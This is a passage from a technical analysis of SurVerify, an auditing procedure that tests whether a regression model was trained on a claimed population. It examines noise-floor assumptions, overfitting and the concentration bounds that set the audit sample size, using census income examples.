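The assumption is unnecessary for a linear model with no limit on its weights. If the residual of $f^*$ were correlated with age, a small change to the weight on age would reduce the loss, and $f^*$ would not be the best model. So $\mathbb{E}[x_j\eta]=0$ for every input $x_j$. The difference $f_S-f^*$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the cross term is also zero. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, stress that this follows from fitting by least squares and holds even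 when the true relationship is curved.

An example from the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) illustrates the identity. The outcome is $y=x^2$ plus noise with constant variance $\sigma^2$, and $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best line is $x-\tfrac16$. Its mean squared distance from the curve is $\tfrac{1}{180}$, so the noise floor is $\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{180}$. If the deployed model is the flat line $\tfrac13$, it differs from the best line by $x-\tfrac12$, a squared distance of $\tfrac{15}{180}$, and its mean squared distance from the curve is $\tfrac{16}{180}$. Its prediction error is therefore $\sigma^2+\tfrac{16}{180}$, which is exactly the noise floor plus the squared distance from the best line, even though the true relationship is not linear.

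Kernel regression works the same way, with the transformed inputs in place of the original ones. The residual has to be uncorrelated with the transformed inputs because the difference between two kernel models can be a nonlinear function of the original inputs.

### What a limit on the weights changes

All three model classes that Basu and colleagues consider limit the norm of the weights to at most 1. The best model in the class may therefore be at that limit, where larger weights would reduce the loss further but aren't allowed. In that case, its residual is correlated with the inputs, so the cross term need not vanish.

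The sign of the cross term is known, though, because these classes are convex: any weighted average of two models in the class is also in the class. Start at $f^*$ and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards $f_S$. The expected loss changes by

$$2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S(x)-f^*(x))(f^*(x)-y)\big]+t^2d^2 .$$

The change cannot be negative, since $f^*$ is the best model in the class. For very small $t$ the second term is negligible, so the expectation in the first term must be at least zero. Twice that expectation is the cross term, and therefore

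$$L^*(f_S)-\nu^*\;\ge\;d^2 .$$

*Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* (Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) uses the same inequality for linear models whose weights have a bounded norm.

The excess loss can be much larger than the squared distance. Suppose the only input is $x=\pm0.5$ and income is exactly $1.6x$, or $\pm0.8$. With the weight limited to 1, the best model is $f^*(x)=x$, which misses every income by 0.3 and has a noise floor of 0.09. A deployed model with a weight of 0.6 predicts $\pm0.3$, so its squared distance from $f^*$ is 0.04, but its loss is 0.25 and its excess loss is 0.16. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the model is within the tolerance, but its excess loss is above the threshold of 0.15. This gap between excess loss and squared distance can cause a false rejection but never a false acceptance, and there is no gap if the limit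 doesn't bind on the claimed distribution.

Developers often use a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit, and then the inequality can fail. In the same example, suppose the penalised fit to $D^*$ has a weight of 1 and the developer's penalised fit to other data has a weight of 1.4. The developer's model misses each income by 0.1, so its loss is 0.01. This is lower than the 0.09 loss of the penalised fit to $D^*$, even though the squared distance between the two models is 0.04.

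The inequality can also fail for classes that are not convex. Basu and colleagues extend one of their results to sparse models, which use at most $s$ inputs. The average of two such models can use more than $s$ inputs, so this class is not convex. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, let income be $0.51x_1+0.49x_2$, and allow the model one input. The best model is $0.51x_1$, with a loss of about 0.24. The model $0.49x_2$ has a loss of about 0.26, so its excess loss is only 0.02, but its squared distance from the best model is 0.50. *Extending the scope of the small-ball method* (2017) handles general classes with a Bernstein condition, which requires the excess loss to be at least a fixed fraction $1/B$ of the squared distance. In this example, $B$ would have to be about 25. If the true relationship uses only $s$ inputs, the cross term is zero and the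 inequality holds.

### Noise that varies from worker to worker

Basu and colleagues also assume that the noise has the same variance for every worker. The identity doesn't require this. Buja and colleagues show that, for workers with inputs $x$, the mean squared residual of the best linear model is

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta^2\mid x]=\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-f^*(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

The first part is the model's misfit and the second is the noise variance. The noise floor is the average of their sum over the population, and either part may vary with $x$. Suppose the model fits perfectly, half the workers are salaried with a noise variance of 0.05, and the other half are self-employed with a variance of 0.55. The noise floor is then 0.30, and any other linear model has an expected loss of 0.30 plus its squared distance. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that noise can be uncorrelated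 with the inputs while its variance still depends on them. The census income data violate the assumption of constant variance, but that alone doesn't invalidate the identity.

Varying noise causes problems when the auditor uses the training loss as the noise floor. If only one in ten workers in the training distribution is self-employed, the training noise floor is $0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.55=0.10$ rather than 0.30.

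### The assumption that both populations are equally noisy

Let $\nu_S$ be the training floor, the smallest expected loss that any model in the class can reach on $D_S$. In their appendix, Basu and colleagues set $\nu_S=\nu^*$ (equation 11) and present this as following from their noise assumption. But constant variance within each population doesn't make the two variances equal. Their equality is a further assumption about two distributions that the auditor suspects are different.

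Call the expected loss on $D^*$ minus the training loss the gap. The auditor estimates the gap from the audit sample, and it has three parts:

$$L^*(f_S)-\hat L_S(f_S)=\underbrace{L^*(f_S)-\nu^*}_{\text{excess loss}}+\underbrace{\nu^*-\nu_S}_{\text{difference in floors}}+\underbrace{\nu_S-\hat L_S(f_S)}_{\text{error in the training loss}} .$$

With a large training sample, the last part is close to zero. If the excess loss equals the squared distance, the auditor is measuring

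$$d^2+(\nu^*-\nu_S).$$

The auditor sees only the sum of the noise floor and the squared distance, so a difference in floors can be mistaken for distance or can hide it. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, SurVerify should accept at squared distances up to 0.05 and reject above 0.25, and its threshold is 0.15.

Suppose a developer trains on the distribution with few self-employed workers but claims a population where half are self-employed. The same formula is best for both, so the deployed model and the reference model are identical. The training loss is 0.10 and the loss on the claimed population is 0.30. SurVerify rejects the model because of this 0.20 gap, even though the model is the best one for the claimed population.

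SurVerify can also make the opposite error and accept a model it should reject. Suppose a developer trains on sales staff paid by commission, whose incomes are hard to predict, so the training floor is 0.30. Incomes in the claimed population are steadier, and the floor there is 0.10. The deployed model's predictions typically differ from the reference model's by about 0.55, a squared distance of 0.30. Its loss on the population is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. The gap between this loss and the training floor is only 0.10, so SurVerify accepts.

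| | Few self-employed in training | Sales staff in training |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0 | 0.30 |
| Training floor | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Population floor | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the population | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SurVerify's verdict | reject | accept |
| Correct verdict on fit | accept | reject |

Drawing more audit records only makes these wrong verdicts more certain, because the gap itself is misleading.

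SurVerify's guarantee does not allow for any difference between the noise floors. Its threshold of $3\varepsilon$ is $2\varepsilon$ from both the acceptance limit and the rejection limit. Basu and colleagues set aside $0.1\varepsilon$ of that margin for error in the training loss and the other $1.9\varepsilon$ for sampling error in the audit. An auditor who expects the floors to differ slightly could draw more audit records, which would reduce the sampling error and free some of the margin to cover the difference. If the floors differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ (0.10 in these examples), no number of records can protect against both false acceptance and false rejection.

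### Equal noise, unequal floors

Even if the noise is the same everywhere, the floors can differ because they include the model's misfit. Buja and colleagues point out that a straight line may fit a curve well over a narrow range of inputs and badly over a wide one.

In the example of $y=x^2$ plus noise, suppose a developer trains on a large sample with $x$ uniform between $-1$ and 1, but claims that $x$ was uniform between 0 and 1. The best line for the training distribution is the flat line $\tfrac13$, so the training loss is about $\sigma^2+\tfrac{4}{45}$. The flat line has the same loss on the claimed distribution, because $x^2$ has the same distribution in both cases. The gap is therefore zero, and the model passes at any tolerance. Yet the best line for the claimed distribution is $x-\tfrac16$, and the squared distance between the two lines is $\tfrac{1}{12}$, or about 0.083. An auditor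 with a tolerance of 0.01 should reject this model, because its distance is above the rejection threshold of 0.05.

The noise assumption of Basu and colleagues, read literally, holds here because the residuals from each best line have the same variance at every $x$ and no correlation with $x$. Ruling out this case requires the stronger assumption that the best model predicts the mean outcome at every $x$.

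### Why diagnosing the loss doesn't recover the distance

Other researchers have studied why a model's loss changes from one population to another, and their methods might seem to offer a way to separate distance from noise. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use an exact split. Let $z_S(x)$ and $z^*(x)$ be the model's mean loss on workers with inputs $x$ in the training distribution and in the claimed distribution. The change in expected loss is

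$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D^*}[z_S(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{D_S}[z_S(x)]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D^*}[z^*(x)-z_S(x)]}_{\text{outcome shift}} .$$

Covariate shift is the effect of a different mix of inputs, and outcome shift is the effect of different outcomes for workers with the same inputs. In the example with few self-employed workers, the loss rises by 0.20. If the data record whether each worker is self-employed, the whole rise is covariate shift. If they don't, and the other inputs don't predict it, the whole rise is outcome shift. The distance between the models is zero in both cases, so neither term measures it.

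Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use census data to give an example of a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia that is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. One possible reason they discuss is that Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia. Their method compares outcomes only for kinds of people who are common in both populations, and accounts separately for those who are rare or absent in training. If an income model trained only on women were tested on both women and men, the method would attribute the rise in loss to the men, provided the women in the two populations are alike. The auditor would still not know whether the model is far from $f^*$ for men or whether men's incomes are harder to predict.

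Both methods also need labelled records from the training distribution. An auditor who has only the reported training loss cannot use them.

### Overfitting

So far the training loss has been an accurate estimate of the training floor $\nu_S$, but with a smaller sample it is usually too low. The deployed model has the smallest average loss on the training records of any model in the class, so its training loss is no higher than the loss of the best model for $D_S$ on the same records. That model's loss averages $\nu_S$ over repeated samples, so the training loss averages at most $\nu_S$.

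For ordinary least squares, which is linear regression with no limit or penalty, the size of the shortfall is known. If the true relationship is linear and the noise variance is constant, a model with $p$ weights and $m$ records has an average training loss of

$$\nu_S\left(1-\frac{p}{m}\right).$$

Adding an input never raises the training loss, even if the input is irrelevant. For this reason, *Linear Model and Extensions* estimates the noise variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals by $m-p$ rather than $m$.

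Overfitting also makes the model worse on new records. For normally distributed inputs and noise, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy cite an upper bound of order $p\,\nu_S/m$ on the average excess loss of ordinary least squares. With 100 weights, 1,000 records and a floor of 0.30, the training loss averages 0.27 and the loss on new workers from the same population is about 0.33. An honest developer would then show a gap of about 0.06, roughly twice the true squared distance of 0.03. The gap is also twice the squared distance when an honest developer fits a line through two records, since the training loss is zero, the expected loss is 0.02 and the squared distance is 0.01.

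In this setting, the average shortfall in the training loss is never larger than the average squared distance. If a developer's average squared distance is at most $\varepsilon$, overfitting alone therefore cannot raise the average gap above $2\varepsilon$, but it does use up the margin in SurVerify for sampling error. Basu and colleagues prevent this by requiring a training sample large enough to bring the training loss within $0.1\varepsilon$ of the noise floor.

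### Better estimates of the floor

A developer can set aside some records before fitting and report the model's loss on those. Overfitting doesn't make this held-out loss too low, but it overestimates the noise floor because it includes the deployed model's excess loss on $D_S$. For the honest developer with two records, the held-out loss and the loss on the audit sample both average 0.02, so the gap is zero even though the squared distance is 0.01. An auditor who uses a held-out loss therefore can't detect a model that is poor because it had too few records. The auditor is testing only whether the model does worse on the claimed population than on the developer's own.

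If the main worry is overfitting in ordinary least squares, the auditor can instead multiply the training loss by $m/(m-p)$. In the example with 1,000 records, this corrects the loss from 0.27 back to 0.30, and the gap still includes the model's true distance. Neither correction helps when the noise floors differ, because both use only data from $D_S$.

To correct for unequal floors, the auditor needs an estimate of $\nu^*$ from the claimed distribution. Subtracting the true $\nu^*$ gives the correct squared distances: $0.30-0.30=0$ for the model trained with few self-employed workers and $0.40-0.10=0.30$ for the model trained on sales staff. The auditor could estimate $\nu^*$ by fitting a new model to records from $D^*$. But Basu and colleagues show that the number of records needed to reconstruct the reference model grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so the auditor would lose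 SurVerify's main advantage. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2019) shows that, under some conditions on the inputs, an auditor can estimate the floor of the best linear model with fewer records than it takes to learn that model.

Comparing the deployed model's predictions with those of a trusted second model avoids the noise floor, because the comparison doesn't use observed incomes. But the auditor has to be sure that the second model is close to $f^*$, and a copy filed by the developer may not be.

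### What a verdict means if the floors differ

An auditor who cannot estimate $\nu^*$ can still use SurVerify to learn how much higher the loss is on the claimed population than the developer's reported figure. Suppose the average loss on the audit sample is within $1.9\varepsilon$ of its expectation, which is the accuracy SurVerify's sample size is meant to provide. If SurVerify accepts, then

$$L^*(f_S)\le\hat L_S(f_S)+4.9\,\varepsilon ,$$

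and if it rejects at the end of the sample, $L^*(f_S)$ exceeds the training loss by more than $1.1\varepsilon$. Neither statement depends on the cross term, the noise or the choice of reference model. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the two bounds on the rise are 0.245 and 0.055.

For a buyer who cares about performance, both verdicts in the table are then reasonable. On the population, the model trained with few self-employed workers has three times the loss its developer reported, which the buyer would want to know. The model trained on sales staff has a loss of 0.40 against a reported 0.30, which is within the bound. But the buyer would not learn that a model of the same class could have reached a loss of 0.10.

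The expected loss on the population also gives a crude bound on distance, whatever training loss the developer reports. In a convex class the squared distance is at most $L^*(f_S)-\nu^*$, and the floor $\nu^*$ cannot be negative, so $d^2\le L^*(f_S)$. If the loss is at most 0.25, for example, so is the squared distance. The bound is useful only when the loss is small compared with the distances the auditor wants to rule out. The model trained on sales staff has a loss of 0.40, so the bound allows any squared distance from zero to 0.40.

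## How far a sample average can stray: Hoeffding's bound and tighter ones

Every verdict so far has relied on the average loss on the audit sample being close to the expected loss. For SurVerify, the difference must be at most $1.9\varepsilon$, the part of its margin set aside for sampling error. A concentration inequality bounds the probability of a larger difference for a given number of records, so the auditor can use it to work out how many records to draw.

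### Hoeffding's inequality

Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ be independent quantities with the same expectation $\mu$, each certain to lie in an interval of width $R$, and let $\bar Z$ be their average. In an audit, $Z_i$ is the squared error on the $i$-th worker. The standard bound comes from Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a paper from 1963:

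$$\Pr\big[\bar Z-\mu\ge t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2/R^2}.$$

The same bound holds for an average that is too low by $t$ or more, so the probability that the average is off by $t$ or more in either direction is at most $2e^{-2nt^2/R^2}$. The bound depends on the losses only through the width of their range, $R$.

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the usual proof. It starts from Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity exceeds $c$ times its expectation with probability at most $1/c$. Applied to the average directly, this gives a poor bound that doesn't improve with $n$. The trick is to apply it to an exponential instead. For any $\lambda>0$, the average is too high by $t$ exactly when $e^{\lambda\sum(Z_i-\mu)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda nt}$, so

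$$\Pr\big[\bar Z-\mu\ge t\big]\le e^{-\lambda nt}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_i(Z_i-\mu)}\Big]=e^{-\lambda nt}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(Z_i-\mu)}\big].$$

The last step uses independence to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2R^2/8}$. A quantity that stays in an interval of width $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$, and the lemma's bound is the value that a normal distribution with that variance would give. Choosing $\lambda=4t/R^2$ minimizes the whole expression and gives the inequality.

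To miss by $t$ or more with probability at most $\alpha$, the auditor therefore needs

$$n\ge\frac{R^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

records. The failure probability enters only through a logarithm, so a tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ is cheap. The width and the accuracy both enter squared. If the losses can range over an interval four times as wide, the auditor needs sixteen times as many records for the same accuracy.

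Hoeffding's bound on the failure probability falls exponentially with the sample size, so it can require far fewer records than Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 4, and the auditor wants the sample average to be within 0.095 of the true mean, with a failure probability of at most one in thirty. Hoeffding's bound requires 3,630 records, while Chebyshev's inequality requires about 13,300 if the variance is as large as possible.

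An auditor who draws workers from a register will not interview anyone twice, so the draws are not independent. Hoeffding's bound still holds for this kind of sampling, called sampling without replacement. As Seldin explains, this is because after a run of high values, the values left to draw are lower on average.

### The range in SurVerify's proof

Basu and colleagues assume that outcomes and predictions lie between $-1$ and 1, so squared errors range from 0 to 4 and $R=4$. The limits on the weights and inputs guarantee that predictions stay between $-1$ and 1 for lasso, but not for ridge, where a prediction can reach $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, with ten inputs of size 1 and a weight vector of norm 1. For ridge, the bound on predictions is therefore a separate assumption, which an auditor can enforce by cutting off predictions at $-1$ and 1.

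The published algorithm draws at most

$$\tau=\left\lceil\frac{2}{(1.9\varepsilon)^2}\ln\frac{3}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

records. Basu and colleagues state in the proof that the losses lie in $[0,4]$, but then bound the probability of a miss in the final check by

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\tau^2(1.9\varepsilon)^2}{4\tau}\right).$$

For a sum of $\tau$ losses, each with range $R$, Hoeffding's inequality has $R^2\tau$ in the denominator of the exponent. With $R=4$ this is $16\tau$, but the paper prints $4\tau$, which corresponds to a range of 2. The proof also sets the bound equal to $\delta/3$, but the published $\tau$ makes it $2\delta/3$ because it omits the factor of 2 in front of the exponential.

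With the full range and both directions counted, a failure probability of $\delta/3$ in the final check requires

$$n\ge\frac{8}{(1.9\varepsilon)^2}\ln\frac{6}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the published formula gives 754 records and the corrected one gives 3,630. The second figure follows from setting $R=4$ in Hoeffding's inequality; Basu and colleagues do not publish it.

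The missing factor of 2 is harmless because a model within the tolerance can fail the final check only if the average is too high, and a model beyond the rejection limit can pass only if the average is too low. Each kind of error therefore needs only the one-directional bound, which lowers the corrected figure to 3,015, four times the unrounded published value. The wrong range matters more. If half the losses were 0 and half were 4, the average of 754 of them would miss its expectation by more than 0.095 about 20% of the time, rather than the intended 3.3%. Real losses are rarely this spread out, so SurVerify may well meet its guarantee with 754 records on ordinary data, but the proof does not establish this.

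The rule for rejecting early has the same problem. After $k$ records it allows the summed loss a random excess of $\sqrt{2k\ln(3\tau/\delta)}$, but a range of 4 requires twice as much, $\sqrt{8k\ln(3\tau/\delta)}$. The part of the proof about the training sample does use a maximum loss of 4, so its required size is unaffected.

With the correction, the number of audit records still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The correction multiplies that number by about 4.8 when $\delta=0.1$, whatever the tolerance.

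In the income case, the auditor can manage with fewer records. Incomes are not negative, so on a scale where the highest is 1, they lie between 0 and 1, the upper half of the interval from $-1$ to 1. If the auditor also cuts off predictions at 0 and 1, no squared error exceeds 1, and the number of records required falls by a factor of sixteen, from 3,630 to 227. The cut-offs never increase the loss, since every income lies between them. But the auditor is then testing the model with the cut-offs, so the developer's training loss has to come from that model too.

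### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality treats every set of losses as if half were at the bottom of the range and half at the top. Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that no one improved the inequalities in Hoeffding's paper until 1995, when Talagrand added missing factors to two of them. An auditor can tighten the bound much more by accounting for the variance, because most models predict most workers fairly well and large losses are rare.

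Suppose a model's errors roughly follow a normal curve with a mean square of 0.10. The expected loss is then 0.10, and the variance of the losses is $2\times0.10^2=0.02$. Losses in $[0,4]$ can have a variance of at most 4, which is 200 times as large. The auditor again wants an accuracy of 0.095 with a failure probability of 1/30.

If the auditor knew the variance $V$, Bennett's inequality would guarantee, except with probability $\alpha$, that

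$$|\bar Z-\mu|\le\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{R\ln(2/\alpha)}{3n}.$$

In the example, this takes 101 records. The range now appears only in the second term, which shrinks faster as $n$ grows. But an auditor who doesn't know the expected loss will hardly know its variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced $V$ with the variance $\hat V$ of the sample itself:

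$$|\bar Z-\mu|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(4/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(4/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The larger logarithm and larger second term cover the risk that the sample variance is misleadingly low. If $\hat V$ is 0.02, the auditor needs 583 records, about a sixth of what Hoeffding's inequality requires. The second term accounts for 0.077 of the 0.095, so most of those records are needed to rule out rare large losses rather than to average out ordinary ones.

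The saving grows as the tolerance shrinks, because the first term increasingly dominates. With $\varepsilon=0.005$, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 363,000 records and the empirical Bernstein bound about 9,100. For very small tolerances, both numbers grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The bound is not always tighter than Hoeffding's. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) calculate in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* that, at a failure probability of 0.05, its first term is smaller than Hoeffding's margin only if the standard deviation is below 0.458 times the range. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5 times the range. In small samples, the second term can also make the bound looser than Hoeffding's. The auditor cannot know in advance how many records are needed, because the number depends on a variance that has to be estimated from the sample. Time-uniform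 versions of these bounds let the auditor keep drawing records until the margin is small enough.

### Confidence sets from betting

A confidence set is a set of candidate values for the expected loss that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build one from imaginary gambling. For each candidate value $m$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the expected loss is $m$. When a record with loss $Z$ arrives, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

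$$1+\lambda(Z-m).$$

The gambler chooses the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the record. A positive $\lambda$ is a bet that losses are higher than $m$, and a negative one is a bet that they are lower. For losses in $[0,4]$, the gambler's wealth never goes below zero if $\lambda$ is between $-1/(4-m)$ and $1/m$.

If the expected loss is $m$, the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit. By Markov's inequality, the wealth after $n$ records is then at least $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The confidence set excludes every $m$ against which the gambler's wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, so it excludes the true expected loss with probability at most $\alpha$.

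In the example, the auditor wants to exclude an expected loss of 0.195, which is 0.095 above the true value. The harder direction is showing that the loss is not higher than it seems, so consider that side alone and give it half the failure probability, 1/60. Suppose the gambler always stakes the maximum on low losses. The multiplier becomes

$$\frac{4-Z}{4-0.195}.$$

A worker with a loss of 0.1 increases the gambler's wealth by 2.5%, and a single worker with a loss of 4 wipes it out. If losses are distributed as in the example, wealth grows by about 2.4% per record and reaches 60 after roughly 170 records.

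No method that assumes only the range can do much better. A second population could be the same except that about one worker in 41 has a loss of 4, which makes its expected loss 0.195. A sample that misses all of these workers looks just like a sample from the first population, and the chance of missing them stays above 1/60 until the sample reaches about 166 records. A method that concluded from fewer records that the expected loss is below 0.195 would therefore be wrong too often in the second population.

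| Method | What the auditor must know beforehand | Records in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | range | 3,630 |
| Empirical Bernstein | range | 583 |
| Betting, maximum stake on low losses | range | about 170 |
| Bennett | range and true variance | 101 |

Bennett's inequality needs fewer than 166 records only because knowing the variance rules out the second population. The usual textbook approximation, which treats the average as normally distributed with the observed variance, gives a sample size of about ten records, too few to reliably reveal a problem that affects one worker in 41.

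The figure for betting depends on a good choice of stake. A poor stake still gives a valid confidence set, but it excludes fewer candidates. Gamblers who don't know what to expect can adapt the stake to the records they have already seen. One method averages all permitted stakes, weighting each by the wealth it would have produced so far. Shekhar and Ramdas note that after $n$ records the logarithm of this method's wealth is at most $\ln n+2$ below that of the best constant stake. This gap can be large in small samples. For 170 records the bound is about 7.1, while the gambler needs to reach a log wealth of only $\ln 60\approx 4.1$. An auditor who expects low losses may therefore prefer to fix the stake in advance. A betting confidence set generally has no formula, so a computer has to find its endpoints.

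Waudby-Smith and Ramdas had found in simulations that betting gave much narrower intervals than older methods. Shekhar and Ramdas explained why. Their lower limit on the width of any confidence interval generalises the argument about the second population. For a distribution $P$ and a value $m$ above its mean, they take the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from $P$ to any permitted distribution whose mean is at least $m$:

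$$\mathrm{KL}^+_{\inf}(P,m)=\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q):\ \text{the mean of } Q \text{ is at least } m\}.$$

When $\alpha$ is small, $n$ records can rule out $m$ only if this divergence is at least about $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$, so the interval must extend at least to the value where the divergence reaches that level. The betting interval comes close to this limit. It is at most about twice as wide as the limit would be if $\ln(1/\alpha)$ were increased by a term of order $\ln n$. With suitable stakes, its width in large samples is also provably no greater than that of the Bernstein interval, a close relative of Bennett's that also requires the true variance.

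Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply such bounds to a problem close to the auditor's. They compare a deployed model's loss on new data with its loss on held-out data from the original source, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a tolerance. They recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses because, when that variance is low, these bounds detect a harmful change much earlier at the same rate of false alarms.

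### Comparing two available models

In situation (a), the auditor also has the developer's filed copy of the model, so it needs far fewer records. If predictions lie between $-1$ and 1, the squared differences between the two models' predictions lie between 0 and 4, as squared errors do, but their expectation is the squared functional distance alone.

If $W$ lies between 0 and 4, then $W^2\le4W$, so its variance is at most four times its expectation. For example, two models at a squared distance of 0.01 give squared differences with a variance of at most 0.04. This bound shrinks as the models get closer, so the auditor can estimate their squared distance more precisely from the same number of samples.

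Multiplicative Chernoff bounds make use of this by bounding the probability that a sum misses its expectation by a given fraction rather than by a given amount. For quantities that are 0 or 1, *Distributed MST* (2019) gives the standard form, which says that the probability that the sum is at most $1-\beta$ times its expectation $M$ is at most $e^{-M\beta^2/2}$. *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations* (2025) points out that Chernoff bounds also hold for independent quantities anywhere between 0 and 1, so the auditor can apply them to the squared differences divided by 4.

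Suppose the auditor accepts if the average squared difference is at most $3\varepsilon$. If the true squared distance is $5\varepsilon$, the rescaled sum has an expectation of $5n\varepsilon/4$, and a false acceptance requires it to fall to three fifths of that. With $\beta=0.4$, the probability is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{5n\varepsilon}{4}\cdot\frac{0.4^2}{2}\right)=e^{-n\varepsilon/10}.$$

A larger distance makes a false acceptance even less likely. If the true squared distance is $\varepsilon$, a false rejection requires the average to exceed three times its expectation. An inequality in Seldin's book, the refined Pinsker inequality, bounds that probability by $e^{-n\varepsilon/6}$. Both error probabilities are therefore at most $\delta$ if

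$$n\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac1\delta .$$

Moving the threshold down to about $2.7\varepsilon$ would balance the two bounds and reduce the 10 to about 7.5.

With $\delta=0.1$, the comparison takes 461 records for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 4,606 for $\varepsilon=0.005$. The loss-based check under Hoeffding's inequality takes 3,630 and about 363,000. Reducing the tolerance tenfold multiplies the number of records by 10 for the comparison and by 100 for the loss-based check. The comparison can also use unlabelled records.

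The loss-based test can't match this rate because the noise floor doesn't shrink with the tolerance. If the floor is 0.30, the auditor has to detect a difference of a few hundredths in the average of losses that vary widely even for the reference model.

### Incomes without an upper limit

All of these bounds require a known range, and income has none. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that squared error is bounded only if the outcomes are. They consider bounded outcomes a reasonable assumption for rainfall but perhaps not for financial losses. Without a bound or some other assumption about extreme values, we cannot tell from any sample how far its average is from the expectation.

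Suppose one worker in a million has an income of 1,000 on a scale where almost everyone else is below 1. The squared error for each such worker is about a million, so together they add about 1 to the expected loss. A sample of 3,630 workers has a 99.6% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the sample average will be too low by about 1, and the tester can't detect this from the sample.

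Basu and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that a survey has finitely many entries and can be normalised. But dividing by the largest income in the training sample doesn't limit incomes in the population, so the audit sample may include someone who earns more. They report that SurVerify also works in experiments on unbounded data whose extreme values are rare, and leave the theory for such data to future work.

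The auditor can instead choose a ceiling before drawing any records. Suppose the ceiling is a million dollars, and incomes and predictions are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so no squared error exceeds 1. A tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.05$ then allows a typical difference of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 224,000 dollars, between the deployed and reference models. A tolerance that loose would be useless for predicting most people's incomes. To limit the typical difference to 10,000 dollars, the auditor must set $\varepsilon=0.01^2=0.0001$. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 57 million records at the same failure probability, but the whole 2018 income dataset of Ding and colleagues has fewer than 1.7 million.

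With a ceiling of 200,000 dollars, the same difference of 10,000 dollars corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.0025$, and about 91,000 records are enough. The number of records grows with the fourth power of the ceiling, because the range of the squared error grows with the square of the ceiling and Hoeffding's inequality squares that range again. The number depends on the ratio of the ceiling to the difference the auditor will tolerate, so changing the units doesn't affect it as long as the auditor converts $\varepsilon$ too.

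A high ceiling matters less in bounds that use the variance, because the range appears only in their second term and isn't squared. But these bounds may help less with incomes than the earlier example suggests, because a few very high earners can make the variance of the losses large.

Clipping incomes at a low ceiling changes both the claim under test and the reference model. If the ceiling is $200,000, every higher income is replaced with $200,000, so a model that predicts $200,000 for someone who earns $5 million has no error. To see the effect on the reference model, suppose that among workers with the same inputs, nine in ten earn $100,000 and one in ten earns $1.1 million. Their mean income is $200,000, but clipping lowers it to $110,000. If an honest developer trained a flexible model on unclipped incomes, it would predict $200,000 for these workers, which is $90,000 above the new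 reference. Dividing that difference by the ceiling and squaring it gives about 0.20. If many workers were like this, the auditor would reject the model even though it was trained on the population the developer named.

The auditor and the developer therefore have to agree on the ceiling before training, and the developer has to use clipped incomes both to fit the model and to compute the training loss. Clipping the squared errors instead would not change the model, but a clipped squared error is no longer the sum of a squared distance and a noise floor.

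Comparing two available models avoids most of these problems because the comparison doesn't use incomes. Only the predictions must be bounded, and a linear model's predictions are bounded whenever its inputs and weights are.

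## Accept and reject thresholds and the division of the error budget

Once the auditor knows how far a sample average can stray, they must decide where to put the threshold between acceptance and rejection and how to divide the risk of a wrong verdict among the steps of the test. SurVerify puts the threshold at three times the tolerance and splits the risk into thirds. An auditor who considers one kind of error worse than the other can do better with a different threshold and split.

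### The procedure and its guarantee

The auditor starts by choosing a model class, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an error budget $\delta$. Apart from a rule for rejecting early, which the next section covers, SurVerify has five steps:

1. Check that the training sample reaches the minimum size for the model class, and calculate the number $n$ of audit records.
2. Fit $f_S$ to the training sample.
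3. Record the training loss $\hat L_S(f_S)$.
4. Draw $n$ records from the claimed distribution and average the squared errors of $f_S$ on them.
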